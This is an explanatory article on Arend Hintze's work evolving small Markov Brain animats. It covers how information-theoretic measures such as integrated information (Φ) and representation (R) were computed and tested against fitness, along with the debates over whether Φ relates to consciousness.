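# Arend Hintze's research on integrated information and representation in evolved artificial agents

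## Evolving agents small enough to record completely

Arend Hintze works on neuroevolution, the breeding of artificial brains by mutation and selection. *Experts in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from Dalarna University in Sweden, lists him as a professor of microdata analysis there. He previously worked at Michigan State University, where his most frequent co-author, Christoph Adami, is based. With Adami and various other colleagues, he has spent more than a decade evolving animats, which are very small simulated agents with a few sensors, a few motors and a small network between them, and measuring what happens inside them.

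Hintze's papers all address how to measure what happens inside an agent that nobody designed. Unlike an engineer, evolution leaves no plan that explains what each part is for. *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (Hintze and Adami, 2023) describes both natural and artificial networks as black boxes. Hintze and his colleagues partly avoid this problem by keeping the agents small. When a network has only 12 or 16 on-off nodes, a computer can record its full state at every moment, along with the state of the world, and the researchers can then analyze the record with information theory. They have relied mainly on two measures: integrated information, which comes from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, and R, which measures how much information an agent's internal states hold about its world beyond what its sensors show.

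### Counting information

Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable, in bits. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has two outcomes of probability ½, so its entropy is 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X:Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

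Here H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. If X and Y are fair coins tossed separately, the pair has four equally likely outcomes and 2 bits of entropy, so I = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If Y instead copies X, only heads-heads and tails-tails remain, the pair has 1 bit of entropy, and I = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The result would be the same if X copied Y, or if something else determined both, so mutual information is evidence of a connection but not of its direction.

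Conditional mutual information is what X and Y still share once a third variable, Z, is known:

I(X:Y|Z) = H(X,Z) + H(Y,Z) − H(Z) − H(X,Y,Z)

If Y is still a copy of X and Z is an unrelated coin, the sum is 2 + 2 − 1 − 2 = 1, as before. If Z is also a copy of X, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, because Y adds no information about X once Z is known. For an animat, X stands for a fact about the world, Z for the sensors and Y for the memory.

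Conditioning can also increase the information two variables share. Suppose X and Y are independent fair coin flips and Z is 1 exactly when they differ. X and Y share no information on their own, but anyone who knows Z can work out X from Y, so the formula gives 1 bit. Logic gates often produce relations like this, so the effect matters for these agents.

### How a Markov Brain works

The network inside most of these animats is a Markov Brain. *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* (Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues, 2011) reported the first published experiment with one, which placed an animat in a maze. According to *Markov Brains* (Hintze, Edlund and colleagues, 2017), the technical introduction to the method, Jeffrey Edlund wrote the software for that experiment and Hintze wrote the framework for the work on representation.

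Every node in the classic version is either 0 or 1. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, used 16 nodes: four sensors, ten memory nodes and two motors. Logic gates connect the nodes. Each gate reads up to four nodes, looks up their pattern in its table and writes the output to up to four nodes. In each cycle, the world sets the sensors, then all the gates read the current state at once and write the next one. The agent then moves according to its motors (01 for right, 10 for left, 00 or 11 for staying put). If two gates write to the same node, it turns on when either of them writes a 1. A node that no gate writes to goes back to 0.

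Because of that last rule, nothing persists by default. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present one, but as *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2019) points out, this does not rule out memory. A node can hold a bit if a gate keeps writing the node's value back into it. Take a gate with the rule "new memory = sensor OR old memory":

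| Sensor now | Memory now | Memory next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the memory node starts at 0 and the sensor reads 0, 1, 0, 0, the node's states are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, counting the starting state. The node stays on after the block has left the sensor's view, so its state still indicates whether a block went past, which the sensor's reading no longer does.

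The gate's flaw is that it never switches off. One of the brains that Marstaller and colleagues evolved to a perfect score contains a version that does. Its node 6 turns on if sensor 0 or node 6 itself was on a moment earlier, provided that node 4 was off. This is the same latch with a reset switch, and it evolved without anyone designing it.

The gates are encoded in a genome, a list of numbers between 0 and 255. A program scans the list for the pair 42, 213, which marks the start of a gene. The next two numbers set how many inputs and outputs the gate has, the ones after that set which nodes it reads and writes, and a longer stretch fills in its table. A mutation can rewire a gate, change an entry in its table, or create or destroy a gate. The starting pair appears by chance only once in 65,536 positions on average, so Marstaller and colleagues inserted four copies into each random genome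 of 5,000 numbers to get evolution started.

### Test, select, copy, repeat

In his 2017 Scientific American essay *What an Artificial Intelligence Researcher Fears about AI*, Hintze describes the loop in which the creatures attempt a task, the best performers reproduce, and cognitive abilities evolve over many generations. He gives modest examples of what the machines could do at the time, such as "remember a couple of bits."

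Marstaller and colleagues kept a population of 100 genomes. Each generation, the program built a brain from each genome, ran it through 80 trials and counted its correct decisions. Every success multiplied an agent's score by 1.1 and every failure divided it by 1.1. An agent with 61 correct decisions scored 21 percent more than one with 60, because it had one more multiplication and one fewer division. An agent's chance of leaving offspring was proportional to its score.

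Copying then introduced errors. Each number in the genome had a 0.5 percent chance of being replaced at random, or about 25 replacements in a genome of 5,000 numbers, though most of a genome typically codes for nothing. The genome also had a 2 percent chance of losing a stretch of 256 to 512 numbers and a 5 percent chance of having one duplicated. The offspring took the same test, and the cycle continued for 10,000 generations. The team repeated the experiment 200 times.

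Every agent has exactly one parent, because the algorithm does not mix genomes. At the end of a run, one can therefore trace the best agent's ancestry back to the random genome at the beginning, a chain called the line of descent. The choice of final agent hardly matters, because the lines soon merge going back. Edlund and colleagues, with 300 agents in their last generation, treat the ancestor 1,000 generations earlier as common to all of them.

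Studying only the champion of each generation can mislead, because champions are often lucky. Edlund and colleagues retested their agents on ten new mazes, and in the run they show in detail, the best agent of a generation almost always did worse on the new mazes. Agents on the line of descent did about as well on both the original and new mazes. Their descendants kept succeeding, which luck alone would not explain because it is not inherited.

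The random start also provides a baseline. Marstaller and colleagues generated 100,000 random, unevolved brains to see how well a brain scores, and how much it represents about its world, by chance. As Edlund and colleagues note, biologists can usually estimate a complex animal's fitness only in hindsight, but in a simulation fitness is known exactly because it is the score. This allows a blunt test of any proposed measure of brain complexity. If the measure doesn't rise as the agents get better, something is wrong with it.

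A recording of 80 trials of 20 steps each contains 1,600 moments. If the gates contain no randomness and the network starts each trial in the same state, those moments are everything the agent will ever do in that world. The researchers get the probabilities for the entropy formulas by counting how often each state occurs. But 16 nodes allow 65,536 states and the agent visits only a small fraction of them, so the recording doesn't show how the network would behave from most of its possible states.

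A complete record of a brain does not explain how it works. Marstaller and colleagues published the full logic of one perfect brain in eight Boolean rules, yet they describe designs of this kind as "epistemically opaque", meaning that nobody understands them at a basic level even when every rule is known.

### The falling-block task

The animat of Marstaller and colleagues moves along the bottom row of a world 20 units wide and 20 high, whose left and right edges join. It can move one unit left or right per step. Blocks fall one at a time, each moving one unit down and one unit sideways per step without changing direction. The agent should catch blocks two units wide and avoid blocks four units wide. A block counts as caught if any part of it overlaps the agent after 20 steps. The 80 trials cover every combination of 20 starting positions, two block sizes and two directions. The task is based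 on one by Randall Beer, in which agents told falling circles from diamonds.

The trouble is in the eyes. The agent has four sensors that look straight up, two on each side, with a blind gap of two units between the pairs. If the agent stands still while a block crosses from left to right, its sensors run through these patterns:

| Block | Sensor patterns, step by step |
|---|---|
| Small | 1000, 1100, 0100, 0000, 0010, 0011, 0001 |
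| Large | 1000, 1100, 1100, 1100, 0110, 0011, 0011, 0011, 0001 |

Only three of the eight patterns identify the block's size: 0110 means large, and 0100 and 0010 mean small. The pattern 1100 fits either size, but it lasts one step for a small block and three for a large one, so a motionless agent has to compare one moment with the next. No single pattern gives the direction, because a block moving left produces the same patterns in reverse order. If the agent keeps pace with the block, the pattern stops changing, and the agent has to take account of its own motion to interpret it. It can do this because its gates can read the motor nodes.

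The patterns are good evidence that the task requires memory, but they don't quite prove it, since an agent might in principle use its position as a substitute, moving so that its next view is more informative. Marstaller and colleagues state that only agents with memory can solve the task, but do not report the test behind this claim. *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems* (2015) repeats the claim and adds that agents that fall short of the maximum fitness usually get stuck at about 80 percent of it. Perfect performance evolved in only 18 of the 200 Markov Brain runs.

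### What the experimenter decides

Researchers design everything except the brain, which evolves, and their settings vary from paper to paper. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, shrank the agent to eight nodes and gave it four versions of the block task. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, returned to 16 nodes and compared Markov Brains with two other substrates, or kinds of network: recurrent neural networks and long short-term memory networks.

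| | Edlund and colleagues, 2011 | Marstaller and colleagues, 2012 | Albantakis and colleagues, 2014 | Hintze and colleagues, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Maze | Blocks, 20 × 20 | Blocks, 16 × 36 | Blocks, 16 × 32 |
| Sensors / memory / motors | 6 / 4 / 2 | 4 / 10 / 2 | 2 / 4 / 2 | 4 / 10 / 2 |
| Markov Brain gates | Noisy | Deterministic | Deterministic | Deterministic |
| Generations | 50,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
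| Runs | 64 | 200 | 50 per task | 400 per substrate |

Noise in the gates is probably the largest difference. A deterministic gate always produces the same output for the same input, while a noisy one draws its output from a table of probabilities. If the latch above held its 1 with a probability of 99 percent per step, it would still be on after 20 steps only 82 percent of the time. Edlund and colleagues required a little randomness in every gate, and even a controller they wrote by hand reached only 93 percent of the maximum fitness. They also had to test each agent repeatedly to average out luck. Deterministic brains evolve faster on most behavioural tasks, and researchers can reduce them to Boolean rules.

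The task determines how much memory is useful to an agent. In the easiest version that Albantakis and colleagues used, input from one moment can be enough to tell the two sizes apart, and the agent needs memory only to detect direction. In the hardest version, it must combine input from at least three moments. A measure that tracks memory may therefore look good in one version of the task and poor in another.

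The number of nodes also limits how much information an agent can hold. In *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017), agents with two memory nodes and two motors can hold at most 4 bits, so a low measurement may reflect a small network and an easy task more than how brains work in general.

Mutation rates deserve more attention than they get. Edlund and colleagues scaled theirs to an average of one change per genome per generation, compared with about 25 in the first block experiment. The best rate also depends on the type of gate, because changing a weight in a neural network has a very different effect from changing an entry in a logic table. For this reason, Marstaller and colleagues, who evolved both types, warn against comparing how fast the two improve.

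Finally, the choice of ancestor matters, because a random genome supplies random wiring, and some of it can survive without affecting performance. In the best maze-runner of Edlund and colleagues, three of the four memory nodes were connected to the rest of the network, but a knockout (disabling a node to see whether performance falls) showed that none of the three affected the score. Albantakis and colleagues avoided accidental wiring at the start by beginning with brains that had no connections, and accepted that evolution would then need more generations. This is a sensible trade-off for measuring how integrated a network is, because wiring that doesn't affect performance can still affect the measurement.

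## Measuring integrated information and what it says about consciousness

Integrated information, written Φ, measures how much information a whole network's states provide about its past or future beyond what its parts provide separately. A network that can be cut in two without losing information counts as two networks for this purpose. Edlund and colleagues, including Tononi and Hintze, calculated Φ for their maze-running animats in 2011, using a formula close to one that Barrett and Seth published the same year.

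### Cutting a network into parts

The calculation starts from a recording of the network's states. For each moment, it asks how uncertain the present state remains once the next state is known. This is a conditional entropy: H(now | next) = H(now, next) − H(next). The nodes are then split into parts, and the same question is asked of each part, using only that part's own next state. The difference is the effective information:

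EI = Σ H(part now | part next) − H(whole now | whole next)

For example, suppose two nodes, A and B, swap values at every step, and the recording pools many random starts, so that all four states are equally common. A's next value is a copy of B's present value, so it gives no information about A's present value, and 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The same is true of B. The pair's next state determines its present state, leaving no uncertainty, so EI is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits. If each node instead keeps its own value, its next value determines its present value, and EI is 0.

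| Network | A now, given A next | B now, given B next | Pair now, given pair next | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes swap values | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Each node keeps its value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nodes swap, but only 01 and 10 occur | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A fresh coin toss sets both nodes at each step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two cases are less intuitive. A swapping network that happens to alternate between 01 and 10 scores 0, although its wiring is unchanged, because A's next value is now always the opposite of its present one. Two nodes that copy the same coin flip score 1 bit, although nothing carries over from one step to the next. The formula reflects both correlation between nodes at a single moment and information passing between them over time.

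A two-node network can be cut in only one way. Larger networks can be cut in many ways, and Φ is the EI of the cut at the network's weakest link. To find that cut, Edlund and colleagues divide each cut's EI by the product of the number of parts minus one and the number of nodes in the smallest part, then choose the cut with the lowest result. Without this correction, the search would almost always separate a single node from the rest. Φ is the chosen cut's EI before the division.

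A single disconnected node reduces the Φ of a whole network to 0, so the researchers also search for the main complex, the subset of nodes with the highest Φ. In their example of seven AND gates, the whole network has a Φ of 0.269 bits, while a main complex of five gates has a Φ of 1.327 bits.

All this takes a lot of computation. Ten nodes can be divided up in 115,975 ways, and 16 nodes in about 10 billion. For the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, the number has 458 digits. The search for a main complex repeats the calculation for every subset, and a 12-node animat has 4,083 subsets of two or more nodes. A faster "atomic" version skips the search and treats every node as its own part.

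### One remembered bit

The 2011 maze is a series of walls, each with one door at a random position. While the animat stands in a doorway, a sensor reads 1 if the next door is to the right and 0 if it is to the left or straight ahead. The signal disappears when the animat leaves the doorway, so only an agent that remembers it can use it. The best agent from the 64 runs reached 88 percent of maximal fitness and stored the signal in a single memory node until it got to the next wall. Another agent, which reached 74 percent, used a feedback loop between its memory node and its motors.

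They then ranked the 64 evolved agents, one per run, by fitness and by each of six measures. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Measure | What it counts | Rank correlation with fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Φ of the main complex | Integration across the weakest link | 0.937 |
| Atomic Φ | Integration with every node as its own part | 0.784 |
| Multi-information | Correlation among nodes at one moment | 0.776 |
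| Predictive information | What the sensors now reveal about the motors next | 0.63 |
| Atomic synergy | Atomic Φ minus multi-information | 0.553 |
| Total information | What the whole network's state reveals about its next state | 0.335 |

Φ of the main complex does much better than predictive information. Edlund and colleagues suggest that this is because predictive information ignores memory. An agent that acts on something it saw ten steps ago shows little connection between its present sensors and its next move. They admit that this explanation doesn't fit every run, since predictive information sometimes does well in agents that use memory, and they don't know why.

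One bit of memory can explain only part of the 0.937 rank correlation between Φ and fitness. Agents need that bit to use the door signal, and the runs fall into two groups depending on whether they can, one above 70 percent of maximal fitness and one below about 60 percent. (One run used the signal and still stayed below 60 percent.) If the groups were equal in size, every agent in the upper group outranked every agent in the lower one on both fitness and Φ, and the two measures were unrelated within each group, the rank correlation would be 0.75. An uneven split would give less. Φ must therefore track fitness within the groups too, though Edlund and colleagues give no separate figures for them. The correlations with fitness are barely above 0.75 for atomic Φ and below it for predictive information, so they might reflect little more than whether an agent evolved a memory.

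Multi-information involves no passage of time, yet it does almost as well as atomic Φ, and subtracting it from atomic Φ lowers the correlation to 0.553. Much of atomic Φ's success therefore comes from correlations between nodes at a single moment. The same may be true of the main complex, though this is hard to tell. It usually consisted only of sensors and motors, occasionally with the memory node, and neighbouring sensors are often correlated because they detect the same wall. The values were also small, almost always under 2 bits.

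### Do fit agents need integration?

A correlation cannot show that fitness requires Φ. Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), working without Hintze, tested this stronger claim in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*. They repeated the maze experiment with 126 new populations over 60,000 generations. The correlation across these populations was 0.79, noticeably lower than in the original experiment. When they followed each lineage through time, the correlation averaged 0.69 and varied widely.

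Instead, they found that each level of fitness had a minimum Φ, which rose with fitness. There was no corresponding maximum, so equally fit agents could have quite different amounts of Φ. This explains why the correlation is unstable, since it is high when most agents are near the minimum and falls when many move above it. An agent that the team designed by hand had a Φ of 1.68 bits, just above the minimum for its fitness.

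Joshi and colleagues also tested whether Φ would persist without selection. They evolved 64 populations for 45,000 generations, which produced a maximum fitness of 91 percent and a maximum Φ of 1.57 bits, and then chose parents at random. Within 1,000 generations, the highest fitness was 0.03 percent and the highest Φ was 0.12 bits. Selection clearly maintains Φ, but the agents had lost their other evolved abilities too. When an agent is stuck against a wall, its sensor readings barely change, which would lower almost any measure based on entropy.

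In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, evolution never produced a fit agent below the floor. They conclude that some minimum of complexity is necessary, but that is too strong a conclusion to draw from one type of maze and agents with 12 noisy nodes.

In a 2014 study by Albantakis and colleagues, some agents achieved perfect scores with no integration, which is a reason for caution.

The team used a newer definition of Φ for these eight-node agents and their four versions of the block-catching game. Under this definition, a sensor or motor can never belong to a main complex. A node that only feeds its value back to itself doesn't count as integrated either, because a single node can't be divided, so a simple memory latch has a Φ of 0.

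| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block sizes to catch / avoid | 1 / 3 | 1 / 2 | 1 and 4 / 2 and 3 | 3 and 6 / 4 and 5 |
| Average final fitness | 94.2% | 94.0% | 82.9% | 79.5% |
| Runs ending with a perfect agent (of 50) | 13 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect agents with Φ = 0 | 7 | 6 | – | – |
| Highest fitness with Φ = 0 | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 89.8% |
| Average rank correlation of Φ with fitness | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

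In the easiest task, agents with perfect scores were about as likely to lack integration as to have it. One lineage became integrated and later lost its integration, and its fitness jumped when it did. In Task 4, which demanded more memory, all eight agents that scored above 90 percent had an integrated main complex, and the best of them scored 97.7 percent. Disabling one of the two sensors in Task 1 also made the agents rely more on memory, and their average Φ rose.

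Albantakis and colleagues explain that with at most four nodes between sensors and motors, a network can perform more functions if those nodes work in combination. They acknowledge that a network with a Φ of 0 could in principle solve any of these tasks, given enough nodes and time steps. Integration looks like a good way to save space when memory is scarce. This claim is weaker than the claim that a minimum Φ is necessary, but it has better evidence. The results do not directly contradict the minimum Φ that Joshi and colleagues found, because the two teams calculated Φ differently.

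### From Φ to consciousness

Edlund and colleagues call measures of integrated information "a good candidate for a quantitative measure of consciousness". They argue that a dreaming brain takes in little and does little, so its predictive information vanishes, but its integrated information could still be high. They add that the usefulness of Φ even as a measure of brain complexity, "let alone consciousness", depends on tests in networks more complex than a 12-node maze runner, including ones that can observe their own state.

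Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) links integrated information to consciousness by starting from experience and working towards physics. *System Integrated Information* lists the properties that every experience has according to IIT: it exists, it exists for itself, it is specific, it is a unified whole, it has definite borders and it has structure. The theory turns these properties into requirements for a physical system. As *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0's Realist Idealism* explains, each requirement is necessary for consciousness under IIT, and together they are sufficient. The case for reading Φ as a measure of consciousness therefore depends on accepting both the list of properties and the step from experience to physics.

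The theory has also changed since 2011. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, presented version 3.0, which Albantakis and colleagues used for the block-catching agents. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out the current version. The 2011 Φ uses Shannon entropy and is averaged over the states in a recording, while the later versions are based on causes and effects. For the 2014 agents, the researchers worked out what the network would do next from every possible state, including states it never visited, and then disrupted connections to see how much its causal structure changed. This avoids the problem with the swapping nodes, whose 2011 Φ could be 2 bits or 0 depending on which states occurred. It also means that a high Φ under the old formula doesn't imply a high Φ under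 the new one.

### Programs and feed-forward networks

Under the current theory, even a high score would not make an animat conscious, because an animat is a program. Albantakis and Tononi (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, argue that consciousness depends on the causal structure of the physical machine. They expect an ordinary computer to break down into many small parts with no meaningful causal structure as a whole, whatever software it runs. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that Tononi and Koch hold the same view and think a synapse-by-synapse digital simulation of a human brain would experience nothing. IIT does not require biology, however, and Albantakis and Tononi would regard a silicon brain as conscious if its physical parts had a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain. On this view, the Φ of a simulated animat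 describes a device that somebody could build with the same wiring, not the computer running the simulation.

In what is known as the unfolding argument, critics object that feedback makes no difference to what a system can do. If a deterministic animat always starts in the same state, each of its moves depends only on its sensor readings so far. A feed-forward network, in which signals never loop back, could pass those readings along a chain of nodes and work out the same moves, given enough nodes and time. For an animat with four sensors and 20 steps per trial, storing the readings alone might take 80 nodes, where the original needed ten or fewer, but the behaviour would match and Φ would be 0. The same reasoning extends to a system that talks about its feelings. If two systems answer every question identically, but only one is conscious according to IIT, no experiment based on their answers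 could show that IIT is right.

Albantakis and Tononi accept that a system can generally perform any computation without feedback, though not always practically, citing a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes. But they deny that behaviour settles whether a system is conscious. They point out that a camera can fixate on a dot on a blank screen just as a person can, but the person also experiences an extended space around the dot, and nothing in the camera system need correspond to that experience. They judge a theory of consciousness by whether it accounts for every aspect of the structure of experience in terms of the causal structure of the brain.

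The reply is consistent, but it limits what the animat research can show about consciousness. Edlund and colleagues judged their measures by whether they rose with fitness, which depends on behaviour. If consciousness can vary completely independently of behaviour, a correlation between Φ and fitness cannot support the claim that Φ measures consciousness. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that the advantage of integrated networks could explain why consciousness evolved, but this explanation works only for someone who already accepts IIT on other grounds.

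The dispute continues. *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body* (January 2025) describes IIT as one of the leading frameworks in the neuroscience of consciousness. It also explains one of the theory's stranger commitments, that systems without consciousness do not "truly exist", or exist only from the perspective of a conscious being. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) returns to the question of simulations and cites a paper on feed-forward "philosophical zombies", systems that behave as if conscious but have no experience.

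### Hintze on conscious machines

Hintze's (2016) popular article *The four types of AI* centers its account of consciousness on representation rather than IIT, and never mentions Φ. He sorts machines into those that only react, those with limited memory, those that can represent the thoughts and feelings of others, and those that are self-aware. He describes consciousness as an extension of the third ability, in which a being represents itself and knows about its own internal states. His example is the difference between "I want that item" and "I know I want that item." He writes that AI researchers will ultimately have to understand consciousness and build machines that have it, but that they are "probably far" from self-aware machines. He presents his evolutionary work as a way to let machines build their own representations where human programmers struggle.

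Hintze returned to the subject after chatbots arrived. In *ChatGPT believes it is conscious* (Hintze, 2023), he asked ChatGPT to apply the Turing test to itself. Usually, a human judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. ChatGPT judged that it had passed. Hintze also considered whether there are distinct types of consciousness, and whether the test works only between consciousnesses of the same type.

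*AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes an experiment in which several models were asked "Are you conscious?" in a new chat window in March and April 2026. Gemini 3 Flash replied, "The short answer? No." The paper's title claims more than this experiment can support, since a chatbot's answer about itself depends on its training and on the wording of the question. Under IIT, neither a yes nor a no would count as evidence, because both are things that a program does.

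## Measuring what an agent knows beyond its senses

Marstaller and colleagues define representation as the information about the world that an agent's internal states hold beyond what its sensors show at that moment, and they call their measure of it R. The definition is meant to exclude cases like a digital camera, whose contents share a lot of information with the world because a photograph closely matches the scene. They argue that a camera represents nothing, because it stores whatever reaches its chip and learns nothing from a picture that would affect what it does later.

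The measure grew out of a dispute over whether intelligent machines need internal models. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed linking perception directly to action without them. Marstaller and colleagues argue that this approach stalled at about the level of insects, and that robots without representations can handle only problems that don't depend on past information or other context.

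### Three one-bit worlds

R is the conditional mutual information between the world, W, and the internal states, M, given the sensors, S:

R = I(W:M|S) = H(W,S) + H(M,S) − H(S) − H(W,M,S)

The original formula had more terms. Kirkpatrick (2021) reduced it to these four entropies, which are faster to compute, in *Optimizing for Mental Representations in the Evolution of Artificial Cognitive Systems*, a doctoral thesis that Hintze and Adami supervised.

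Suppose the world, the sensor and the memory are one bit each, and the world bit is a fair coin flip.

| Case | H(W,S) | H(M,S) | H(S) | H(W,M,S) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor shows an unrelated coin flip, memory copies the world bit | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sensor shows the world bit, memory copies the sensor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensor shows an unrelated coin flip, memory stores world XOR sensor | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

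The first case is ordinary memory, and the second is the camera. In the third, conditioning on the sensor increases the information shared between the memory and the world. The memory bit gives no information about the world on its own, but combined with the sensor it determines the world bit exactly.

R therefore measures what the memory adds for somebody who can also see the sensors, which may differ from what the memory holds by itself. Jory Schossau, Adami and Hintze describe R in *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems* as "what a brain knows about its world with its eyes closed". That description fits the first case but not the third, where an agent that closed its eyes would know nothing. Their formula allows for this, because it subtracts the information that all three variables share from the information that world and memory share, and they note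 that the three-way term can be negative. In the third case, world and memory share no information and the three-way term is −1, so R is 0 − (−1) = 1.

In the second case, an agent that stored the world bit long ago, and will still have it after the sensor stops showing it, also has an R of 0 while the sensor shows the same bit. R includes the agent's memory of the bit only when the sensors don't already provide it.

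R also does not distinguish true beliefs from false ones. Marstaller and colleagues point out that representations, unlike sensor readings, can misrepresent the world. But in the first case, R is 0.53 bits whether the memory matches the world bit 90 percent of the time or only 10 percent of the time, because anyone who knows to reverse the usually wrong memory gets the same information from it.

The formula doesn't exclude every camera. A video camera that keeps the previous frame holds information about which way a ball is moving, which the current frame alone doesn't show, so its R for direction can be a full bit. Marstaller and colleagues' second reason for denying that cameras represent is that what an agent represents depends on its goals. The formula doesn't include goals, which they bring in separately by evolving agents for a task and checking whether R rises with fitness.

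### Four features of a falling block

Marstaller and colleagues reduce their block-catching world to four yes-or-no features: whether any sensor is active, whether the block is to the agent's right, whether it is large, and whether it is moving right. They add these features to the recording of an agent's 16 nodes and count how often each combination occurs. The internal states are those of the 12 nodes that are not sensors, including the two motors, which can also serve as memory.

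The same recording gives R for all four features together, for one feature, or for one feature in one node, such as how much node 12 reveals about which side the block is on. In a brain that evolved to play perfectly, some nodes mostly represented one feature and others represented several.

One of the four features, whether any sensor is active, is a strange choice. The sensor readings determine it directly, so R for that feature at the same moment must be 0 if we take the definition literally. Kirkpatrick describes the feature slightly differently, as whether the block is above the agent or beside it, and dropped it because agents typically did not evolve to represent it.

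Estimating R by counting can also give too high a value when gates are noisy. Twelve internal nodes have 4,096 possible states. If the nodes switched completely at random for 1,600 steps, about two thirds of the moments would have an internal state that occurs nowhere else in the recording. Each of those states would seem to identify the state of the world perfectly, so the estimate of R would be large even though its true value is 0. Marstaller and colleagues avoid this problem by using deterministic gates and covering every starting condition.

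### Markov Brains and neural networks

The team compared its 200 populations of Markov Brains with 200 populations of artificial neural networks, also evolved for 10,000 generations. The neural networks also had 16 nodes and evolvable wiring, but each of their gates could only add up weighted inputs and squash the result into a value between −1 and 1. Before evolution, random networks of the two types did not differ in fitness or in R, but the two types diverged as they evolved.

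| | Markov Brains | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a perfect agent | 18 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Correct decisions by the best agent | 80 of 80 | 77 of 80 |
| Rank correlation of R with fitness across runs | 0.55 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| How far the sensors predict the next move, over evolution | Rises, then falls | Rises slightly |
| Atomic synergy, over evolution | Rises | Rises about as much |

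From these results, Marstaller and colleagues conclude that R should be able to measure representations in any cognitive system and "should be predictive of an agent's long-term adaptive success". The neural network results fit the claim about adaptive success poorly. Among the 200 evolved networks, those with more R were no fitter. Average R and average fitness both rose over the generations, but that alone does not show that they are related. In an earlier experiment with fixed-layer neural networks, R stayed roughly constant while fitness increased.

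Hintze and his coauthors speculate that a neural network has trouble storing facts about its world because its gates can do little more than a many-input AND, whereas a Markov Brain can use any logical rule. This could explain why the neural networks ended up with less R on average, but not why the ones with more R did no better than the rest.

The measurement may be partly responsible. To calculate R, the researchers converted negative values in a neural network to 0 and all others to 1, so 0.1 and 0.9 became the same state. They argue that this introduces no bias, but their proof assumes very small steps between values, and here there are only two values. Rounding can only remove information about the world, so the neural networks may have represented more than R measured. The safest conclusion is that R predicts fitness in Markov Brains on this task.

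The researchers also compared an agent's present internal states with the world at earlier moments. In both types of network, R rose as the comparison moved from the present to one and then two steps back, and fell at three. They attribute the peak to processing time, since information needs at least two steps to pass through the network and an agent must see a block twice to tell which way it is moving.

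The first part of this explanation is plausible, but the second cannot account for the peak. A block's size and direction never change during its fall, so an agent that knows the direction now also knows what it was two steps ago. The increase must come from the two features that do change, the block's side and whether a sensor is active. Sensor activity adds nothing to R at the present moment but can add to R for earlier moments, because a node that simply copied a sensor still holds the old reading. Some of the peak may therefore reflect old sensor readings passing through the gates.

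R and integration turned out to be different quantities. As Markov Brains evolved, their moves depended less on what they had just seen and more on their internal states, and this shift was stronger than in the neural networks. Yet the two kinds of network differed only marginally in atomic synergy, the measure of integration that the team used. Marstaller and colleagues infer that atomic synergy is a poor indicator of how well a network remembers. They did not calculate Φ for the main complex, so the comparison covers only the measure that is easier to compute.

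Even a tiny network can have either integration or representation (R) without the other. A simple memory latch has no integration but can have an R of 1, while two nodes that swap values can have 2 bits of integration but an R of 0 if nothing connects them to the world.

### Rewarding agents for what they know

If agents need representations to do well, rewarding representations directly might speed up evolution. A mutation that improves an agent's memory often has no immediate effect on its behaviour, so selection doesn't favour it, and chance may remove it before a later mutation can make use of it. Schossau, Adami and Hintze tested this idea by multiplying each agent's score by 1 + R/Rmax, where Rmax is the largest possible value of R. Going from no representation to the maximum doubles the score. In the version Kirkpatrick used, getting between three and four more decisions right out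 of 64 has the same effect, so the score still depends mostly on the task.

Over 128 runs of the block task, rewarding R made agents adapt faster and reach a higher average performance after 10,000 generations. But R was one of five measures that helped, out of eight tested, and the largest gains came from rewarding a long genome and sparse wiring, two measures that require no knowledge of the world. The team could not use R in the second task, generating random numbers, because it had no outside world for an agent to represent.

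Kirkpatrick repeated the comparison with 800 runs of 40,000 generations and again found a clear advantage for agents evolved with a reward for R. Kirkpatrick also checked whether the reward had hidden drawbacks. In eight tests on block sizes that the agents had not encountered during evolution, the rewarded agents did somewhat better in three and about equally well in five. The reward helped when the sensors were noisy during evolution, but made no difference when Kirkpatrick added the noise only afterward.

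The most practical result is that rewarding R can save time if agents face fewer trials, though they perform slightly worse. Agents rewarded for R that faced a random 16 of the 64 possible trials in each generation ended up with 92.4 percent correct on the full set, and each run took about 1,800 seconds. Agents that faced 32 trials without the reward reached 93.1 percent, but each run took about 2,370 seconds. With the same number of trials, rewarding R was always slower because R takes time to calculate.

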